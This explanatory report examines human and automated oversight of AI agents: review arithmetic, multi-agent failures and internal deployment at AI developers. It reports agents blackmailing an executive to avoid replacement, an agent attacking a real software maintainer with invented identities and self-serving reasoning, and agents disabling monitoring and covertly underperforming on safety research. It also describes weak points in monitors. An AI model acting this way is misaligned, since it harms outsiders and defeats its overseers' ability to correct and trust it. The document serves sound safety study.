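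The agent also stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have been stopping at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

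Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A Claude model made these classifications from limited context that did not show whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later or whether some of the actions were only simulated.

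### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows what a given amount of checking achieves. Let A be the number of actions a day and p the probability that any one of them is harmful. Without review, the agent takes A × p harmful actions a day on average. Suppose people review a share s of all actions before they take effect, and stop a share d of the harmful ones they see. They then stop s × d of all the harmful actions, which leaves

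A × p × (1 − s × d)

uncaught each day.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Staff review 200 actions a day and stop 90% of the harmful ones among them. The share reviewed is 0.2, so 1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.82, harmful actions go uncaught each day. If the business grows to 10,000 actions a day and staff still review 200, the share falls to 0.02 and the number uncaught rises to 10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.9), or 9.82 a day.

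In both cases the staff stop 0.18 harmful actions a day, or one every five or six days. They are as accurate as before, but there are now ten times as many harmful actions. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the number missed, but not to the earlier 0.82 a day, because a 90% detection rate would let one harmful action through each day even if people reviewed all 10,000 actions.

A rate of 90% is also generous to human reviewers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate also fell over the course of a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more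 requests. The agent's auto mode, in which a model reviews every action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

These rates make a large difference to the busier shop, which would have ten harmful actions a day without review.

| Review of 10,000 actions a day | Share reviewed | Detection rate | Uncaught harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review 200, assumed detection rate | 0.02 | 0.9 | 9.82 |
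| Staff review everything, rate from the tester study | 1 | 0.136 | 8.64 |
| Automated check reviews everything, rate from the same study | 1 | 0.89 | 1.10 |

Having a person review the same actions as the automated check would have added little. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The study supports the limited claim that people who face a stream of approval requests are poor at spotting a rare dangerous one. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Still, Anthropic found that its actual users grant 97% of approval requests. When the agent presents a whole plan instead, they reject it 39% of the time. People may review better if they have fewer, larger decisions to make, although users may also reject plans simply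 because they would prefer a different approach.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making auto mode the default for many customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests lead to careless clicking, but points out that the automated check still misses 11% and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. A customer's message to the shop could contain such instructions, which would in effect make the customer a second person giving the agent orders. In a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

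The formula treats every harmful action as equally bad, although one deleted database may matter more than a thousand wrong refunds. It also assumes that reviewers pick actions at random. If the shop can identify risky actions in advance, s should be the share of harmful actions that reviewers see, which may be much larger than the share of all actions they see. If the staff's 200 reviews included half of the harmful actions, the busier shop's uncaught harm would fall from 9.82 to 5.5 a day at the original 90% detection rate.

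The assumption most likely to fail is that d stays the same whatever the agent is doing. An agent's account of its own work can make a harmful action look acceptable, and in that case detection is worst for the actions that matter most.

### Experiments on agents that turn against their operator

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on agentic misalignment, its term for a model taking harmful actions to achieve its goals against the interests of the company it works for. The researchers had each model act as an agent with email access at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail him.

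VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies did so in 65% to 96% of trials. In other scenarios models leaked sensitive defence blueprints, and in the most extreme ones they took actions that could have led to a person's death. No real people were involved, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals. The results therefore show that a model could behave like this, but not how often a shop or bank should expect it in ordinary use.

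The figures are also out of date for some newer models. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this test. But a model may do well because training has changed its behaviour generally, or because it recognises that it is being tested. An incident at a government laboratory in 2026 showed how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart.

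### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks, in which agents had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do.

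In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

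The behaviour occurred in ten of the 122 runs (about 8%), including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). These rates are poor estimates of how often it would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

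AISI had control of the agents, but its oversight was late. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. They had given the agents an internet connection to download software, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

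An instruction probably would not have been enough. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the most serious attack, using a simulator in place of the internet. The agent was continuing from a summary of earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample when it resumed the task. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that an operator would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

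A manager who tests an agent by asking what it would do may therefore learn little about what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

Mythos 5 also tended to justify its actions with bad inferences, which always favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task. Such reasoning is a problem for monitoring because it can make an action appear legitimate. In a separate incident at Anthropic involving the same model, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour for this reason. In the formula, d would have been close to zero for the action that reviewers most needed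 to stop.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked through its reasoning for the main explanation, though some transcripts were hard to interpret.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
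|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also far more likely to identify the exercise as a test of alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-5.5's figure was zero, but its reasoning for holding back mostly concerned practical obstacles, so it might go further where the obstacles were smaller.

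High figures also need careful interpretation, because an agent might behave differently if it took the test to be real. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated. An operator therefore can't safely assume that an agent will be more careful outside a test, since it may not recognise the difference.

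### What governments ask of an operator

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends four kinds of measure. An organisation should first decide whether a task suits an agent, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It should make named people responsible and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It should test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. It should also tell users what the agent can do and train them to supervise it.

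The framework notes that people come to trust automated systems too much, and recommends that organisations check whether their human oversight works. The tester study suggests one way to do this. The shop could occasionally add clearly wrong refunds to its approval requests, block the payments, and record what share its staff refuse. It could then use its own value for d instead of assuming 90%.

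In 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also issued joint guidance on agentic AI. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, give an agent no more access than it needs, and keep people involved in decisions with serious consequences. They say operators should expect an agent to behave unexpectedly at some point, and should prefer arrangements they can reverse and contain, even if those are less efficient.

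For the shop, this could mean a separate refund account that holds £2,000 and that only a person can top up. The agent could still pay the wrong customers without the staff noticing, but it could not pay out more than £2,000 before someone had to decide whether to add money.

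## Many agents run by one organisation

An organisation with more work than one agent can handle can run several and connect them, so that what one agent does depends on what another has done or reported. The agents may send each other messages, or may only share a file that they can both edit. Because one organisation governs all the agents, the system falls in the tier that Reid and colleagues call singular governance.

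*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three problems: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for instance in a market that depends on competition. Miscoordination is the main worry inside one organisation, because all the agents are supposed to have the same goal.

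Few organisations had got this far by the middle of 2026. Reid and colleagues found that planned coordination between agents was rare, and that the main exception was coding products, where one agent starts several others to work on parts of a job. Some customer-service systems use one agent to direct each query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time and the specialist receives the whole original query, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Otherwise, agents mostly interact by accident, as when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar. Most evidence on how groups of agents fail therefore comes from experiments.

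### One claim in three layouts

Suppose a home insurer uses agents to settle a claim for a kitchen damaged by a burst pipe. The agents have to read the documents, check the policy, estimate the repair cost, look for signs of fraud and pay the customer.

When agents are organised as a coordinator and workers, the coordinator divides up the insurance claim. It gives the policy to one worker, the photographs to another and the customer's earlier claims to a third, and they work at the same time. The coordinator then compares their findings and decides what to pay. It can spot if the policy worker and the photograph worker have assumed different dates for the leak. But if the coordinator misunderstands the claim, all the workers get the wrong instructions.

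In a pipeline, the claim passes through the agents in order. The first extracts the facts from the documents, the second decides whether the policy covers them, the third calculates the payment, the fourth checks for fraud and the fifth writes to the customer and pays. Each agent has a narrow job that the insurer can test. But the third agent may never see the photographs, only what the first two agents wrote about them.

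In a group that votes, three agents each assess the whole claim and the majority decides whether to pay. They may vote without seeing one another's answers, or discuss the claim first. The insurer pays for the same work three times in the hope that if one agent makes a mistake, the other two will outvote it.

### What a group gains and costs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, layout and task set, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. They did not test a pipeline. In the layout they call "independent", agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.

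| Layout | Average success rate | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Coordinator with workers | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator, plus some contact between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, the groups did no better than the lone agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a coordinator with workers raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, since the workers could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same layout lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, three agents shared the job of making a wall, but only one did necessary work. Of the other two, one looked up a recipe, which took no time, and one checked an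 inventory that all three could see.

Groups also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a lone agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available. If the pattern holds for newer models, which can do more alone, a group will be worth its cost on fewer tasks. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well agents keep track of what other agents know, reviews earlier comparisons and similarly concludes that the simpler design generally performs better when cost and computing power are equal.

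Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures create. They don't measure how many more tasks fail. The lone agent failed 53.4% of tasks, and independent agents failed 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as many.

According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a group of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent if the agents work on separate parts of a job, their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result. The groups in the main comparison had no more than four agents. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues had accounted for other factors. The table supports the more modest conclusion that joining answers together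 without comparing them is worse than using one agent.

### Misread messages

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure by studying records of agents at work, then applied it to 1,642 records from seven open-source systems, using a language model for most of the labelling. Flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles, accounted for 44.2% of the failures, and inadequate checking of the result for 23.5%. The other 32.3% were failures of coordination, such as agents leaving out information that another agent needed or guessing when they should have asked.

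Cemri and colleagues label these coordination failures "inter-agent misalignment", although the agents' goals did not cause them. The one-in-three figure is a share of failures, not of all runs. The systems failed in between 41% and 86.7% of runs, but they used models from the generations of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so those rates are a poor guide to what a business would see today. The share of failures due to coordination may change less, because many of the failures came from how people had organised the agents. For this reason, Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't be enough. Two redesigns they tried raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, but many runs still failed.

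Misreading is most likely when agents pass work to one another in free text. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent normally deals with executives at head office, so it fills in the details it would use for them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

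The countermeasure is a form with required fields. If the airport field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. Someone has to work out in advance which details matter, though, and anything without a field may get lost. The contractor also has to answer more questions. Forms don't solve the whole problem. *ToMAS* notes that agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when every message arrives intact.

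### Errors that cascade

In a pipeline, a small error rate at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose each of the insurer's five agents does its job correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the claim. The chance that all five get it right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.774.

So the insurer mishandles almost one claim in four, even though every agent would pass a test that required 95% accuracy. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that no later agent corrects an earlier one's mistake.

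Later agents repair some mistakes, but perhaps not many. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. A mistake can also grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If the insurer's first agent misreads the date of the leak, the second may conclude that the policy had lapsed, and the fourth may treat a valid claim as attempted fraud.

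Errors cascade when each agent accepts its input as sound and nobody checks the result against the original request. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that estimated probabilities. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

The insurer could add a check after every step. If each check caught and corrected four errors in five, the reliability of a step would rise from 95% to 99%, and that of the whole pipeline to about 95.1%. This would add five checks to every claim and delay it. A single check at the end would take less work, but it would have to come before the fifth agent sends the money. Either way, the improvement depends on the checker not making the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

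### False consensus

Voting has the same weakness. Suppose three agents each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a policy covers a claim. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If an insurer has three AI agents judge each claim and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%, and the insurer has paid for two votes that add nothing. If they behaved like identical copies on half the claims and independently on the rest, the rate would be 6.4%. A unanimous vote would look equally convincing in all three cases.

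*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using more than 350 models in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

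These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together, so they can't be used directly in the voting calculation. They matter because wrong votes are less dangerous when they differ. If two of the insurer's agents propose the same wrong payment, it wins the vote, but if they propose different ones, there is no majority and a person can review the claim.

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models built on the same base. The more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes buying from several suppliers a less promising fix. Flawed test questions may account for part of this similarity among accurate models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a similar test in which models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Accurate models would tend to agree in such cases, and a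 researcher relying on the answer key would count their agreement as a shared error. A flawed key would not so easily explain why models from one company resemble each other.

Shared errors also make a model worse at checking other models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more.

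Agents that would have made different errors can end up agreeing if they see one another's answers. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues report that this carries over into discussions between agents, which drift towards the apparent majority view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

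An insurer could use different models and have them vote before they see each other's answers. The agents would then lose whatever they might have learned from discussion. Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. In a small trial on web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that mixed teams under a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. The insurer would also have to test and maintain several models where one might have been enough.

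### Gradual drift from the facts

A cascade starts with an error that passes from one agent to the next. In drift, the agents' shared records gradually become less accurate, even though each agent reasons sensibly from them. Drift can happen when agents write to the same files or memory and nobody checks the contents against an outside source.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days looking for its contents, with more than eight hours of running time for each agent. People told them repeatedly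 that there was no list, and eventually a person had to stop the search.

The group already contained different models, and this still happened. A label on each shared file, recording who made it and from what evidence, would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. For the insurer, the label might show that a note about "possible earlier fraud" on a customer's record came from an agent's guess rather than an investigator. Agents would have to record a source for everything they wrote, and staff would have to keep some trusted records that agents could not edit. Reid and colleagues don't consider any of the remedies a clean fix.

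### Agents that give orders to agents

Some agents can pass work to others or start new ones, which creates a risk whenever the receiving agent assumes that a request is authorised. Suppose an insurer doesn't allow its document agent to make payments. A forged letter in a claim file says that a payment is overdue, and the document agent asks the payment agent to send the money. The payment agent has permission to pay and treats the request as genuine. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. It happens in ordinary software too, but language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question whether the agent or person instructing them has the authority to do so.

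Before making each payment, the payment agent could check that a person with the right authority has approved it. The insurer would have to give every running agent its own identity, linked to a named member of staff. The checks slow down long jobs, and some will hold up legitimate payments.

New agents can also keep running after the one that started them has stopped. If staff stop a coordinator but the stop signal doesn't reach its workers, the workers may continue unsupervised. An automatic time limit would end them, but it would sometimes cut off a legitimate job.

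### More output than people can review

Adding agents increases the number of actions to review, and the messages between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to results from small groups. Extrapolated to ten agents sharing a task, it predicts about 157 turns, compared with seven for a lone agent. If that holds, review could quickly fall behind. The record is also harder to follow, because the reasoning behind a single decision, such as an insurance payment, may be scattered across five agents' logs, none of which looks wrong by itself.

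A common response is to let automatic rules handle small, reversible actions and send people only the large or irreversible ones. But harm can build up from small actions. For example, an agent that underpays every claim by £20 might never trigger a review. Reviewers who see only exceptional cases may also become worse at judging ordinary ones, so Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some routine decisions for people, though this reduces the saving.

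### Why single-agent tests do not certify the group

An insurer can't conclude that a whole system is safe just because every agent in it passes a safety test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by constructing two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

In a more ordinary hypothetical example, one of the insurer's agents reads customers' medical details but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can email outsiders but has no access to customer records. Each passes a test for leaks when tested alone. Once the two are connected, the first mentions a diagnosis in its notes on a claim, and the second forwards the notes to a plumber.

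Testers have to run the agents together to find such a failure. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging the combined record of every agent's actions and messages, and repeating the test with different agents or a different layout. Reid and colleagues add that testers should introduce faults, for example by making one agent unavailable or corrupting a message, and see whether the other agents contain or spread them.

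Testing in this way requires many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes and each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations. For one restricted kind of system, *Pandora's Toolbox* describes a test that would settle whether a group is safe, but the number of steps it may need rises exponentially with the number of agents. If one agent required 1,000 steps, three could require a billion. A passing result may also soon become outdated, because replacing one agent's model changes what the others receive. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that developers still tested AI systems in isolation, even though those systems would soon be interacting.

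### From costly to catastrophic

These failures mostly waste money and time. The travel agent bought the wrong ticket, and the AI Village agents spent days looking for a list. An insurer with a bad pipeline would wrongly refuse claims, which could be serious for customers, but the insurer could correct the decisions and switch off the system. Miscoordination also tends to make a group less effective at whatever it is doing, including anything harmful.

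These failures would be harder to contain with more agents. A few agents that misread policies produce a backlog of complaints, but thousands of copies could make the same wrong decision across a whole market.

The setting matters more, because in critical infrastructure people could be hurt before staff had time to reverse a mistake. Reid and colleagues report that the Australian telecommunications company Telstra has already run a trial in which agents detect an outage and move critical network functions to working hardware. If the agents wrongly agreed on which hardware was working, they could turn a small fault into a large one, though engineers with a manual fallback could still limit the damage. Hammond and colleagues expect groups of agents to spread into energy and transport, and note that some already recommend actions to military commanders.

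Voting and cross-checking are designed to catch honest mistakes, so they offer little protection against misaligned agents that share a goal the organisation didn't intend. A checker could approve actions it should block, and agents could split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated on something their operator never authorised. Better coordination would make such a group more dangerous, so an organisation that improves how its agents work together also needs a way to stop them that doesn't depend on their cooperation.

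## Use inside the company that builds the system

The companies that build AI agents also run some of the largest groups of them. At Anthropic, for example, about 30,000 research and engineering agents help build the next Claude. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) limits the term "internal deployment" to systems that only their developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) includes any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as research, evaluations or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The second definition covers more of the danger, because a publicly sold model becomes riskier when its developer gives it an employee's access.

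### Why developers use their best models first

A developer needs time to test a new model before release, and its staff start using the model in the meantime. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

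Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a model to themselves. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that does some of the researchers' work helps a company build a better model sooner. Releasing it would give rivals the same help. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep some of their most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as they used them.

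By autumn 2026 Anthropic had three internal models stronger than anything it had released, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public learned of them because Anthropic had given inside access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI.

Caution can also widen the gap between a company's own use of a model and its public release. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, quotes at length from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. According to the essay, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on successors for 14 days, except on safety. The pause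 on releases has no fixed end, so Anthropic's staff could be using a new model long before outsiders can test it.

### What is different inside

Unlike an agent that works with a shop's or an insurer's records, an agent at an AI company may work with the code that trains models, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe, and the computers that run both. It may also have access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.

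Developers also make "helpful-only" models for internal use, without the restraints they add to public versions, to measure what a model can do. Outside researchers cannot probe a model for weaknesses unless the company releases it.

Delaney and colleagues distinguish the threat of a model acting harmfully on its own initiative from that of an employee misusing or stealing it. They examine means, motive and opportunity for both. Either threat could lead to sabotaged research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, or stolen weights. A company can do more about opportunity than about means or motive, but research agents need broad access to code and computing power to be useful.

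### Handing over the work

Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents a "handoff". It has three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Nearly all the figures on the handoff come from the companies, which publish them voluntarily and measure different things.

Agents now do most of the coding. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's November figure that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its systems. OpenAI reported in the same month that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

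Anthropic also rates research tasks, not just coding, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above. At level 3, agents do large pieces under close direction, while people make the judgements and put the pieces together. At level 4, an agent completes most of a task from a general request and a person supervises. The share at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic found no category of work at level 5. It noted in its September post on these measurements that its own models had done the rating.

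Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies are close to handing over this part completely. The ratings don't support a conclusion that strong, because people were still directing agents closely in most of the work. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants.

Companies face pressure to keep automating partly because each step they automate saves a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose an experiment has ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. If an agent does the first step almost instantly, the experiment takes nine days and runs about 11% faster. Once only two human steps remain, automating one of them halves the time. The last human steps therefore look like the most worthwhile to automate. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

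### Handing over the review

AI monitors now do most of the reading for signs of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic's published figures make it possible to estimate how much people still see. The 100,000 or so transcripts that its monitors flag each week are one to two in every thousand. The total is therefore between

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week.

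People read about 50 of them, so the human review rate is between

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.5 per million and 50 ÷ 50 million = 1 per million.

Pistillo and colleagues give this calculation in a footnote, but their summary says only that people review "less than 0.01%" of agent activity, which could mean any rate below 100 per million. The looser figure also covers OpenAI, whose reporting implied that between 10 and 100 of every million coding transcripts went to people for review.

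These rates count only dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, not engineers reading an agent's code before accepting it. The 50 transcripts are also far from a random sample. Automated filters choose them, and AI summaries help people read them. Fifty might be enough if the filters reliably put the worst cases first, but Anthropic has said that it did not extensively test the summaries and the human review, so outsiders cannot tell whether 50 is enough.

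An AI monitor may also miss what an agent does because it has the same blind spots as the agent. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about.

The speed of the response also matters. In September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training run that should not have allowed it. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff did not end the run for another two and a half hours. Better detection would not have shortened most of this delay, because it came after a person was involved.

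A sudden surge of flags could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take reviewers 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. They accept that staff could work faster in an emergency. The estimate also depends on the filters passing on every flag, when in an ordinary week they pass on only one in 2,000.

### Handing over the decisions

People have kept the most control over decisions. They still choose the main research directions, and senior staff or committees decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues, who call these consequential choices "go/no-go decisions", found no company that had handed them to agents. This is the best evidence that the handoff is far from complete.

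Agents are nevertheless starting to make smaller decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was setting the direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A person's approval also means less if an agent has prepared the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which an agent was secretly instructed to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure probably overstates the agent's influence. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which.

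### How a flaw could pass to a successor

This setting differs from the others mainly in that an agent can affect the models that come after it. Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its unintended goals to a more capable one. The cycle can occur only if every step below succeeds, and researchers have seen only the first three, some only in part.

| Step | State in late 2026 |
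|---|---|
| Tests fail to reveal that an agent is misaligned | Shown by experiment. Standard tests failed to tell "Hacker-Opus", which Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned, from ordinary models |
| The company gives the agent work that shapes a successor | Observed. Agents produce and filter training data and help score the answers of models in training |
| The agent works against the company's intentions | Observed in part. OpenAI has disclosed agents that disabled monitoring and underperformed covertly on safety research |
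| The agent puts its own goal into the successor's training | Conjecture |
| The agent manipulates the successor's tests so that staff miss the change | Conjecture |
| The successor does the same to the next model | Conjecture |

In the fourth step, an agent could alter the successor's training examples or its reward signal, the score that determines which behaviour training strengthens. Less directly, it could do poor work on alignment, leaving the company without a way to fix an existing flaw.

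The main weakness in this argument is the motive it assumes. To start such a cycle on purpose, an agent would have to care about its successors' goals. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 seem mostly to have been trying to finish their current task. An agent aiming for a high score today has no obvious reason to try to influence the goals of a model that doesn't exist yet.

A flaw could also pass from one model to the next by accident. Suppose a model tends to accept persuasive answers even when they are wrong, and the company uses it to score a successor's answers. Training would then reward the successor for being persuasive. If the company later used the successor as a scorer, the flaw could persist or grow. On subjects where the right answers are known, staff could look for this flaw by checking a fixed set of the scorer's judgements against those answers.

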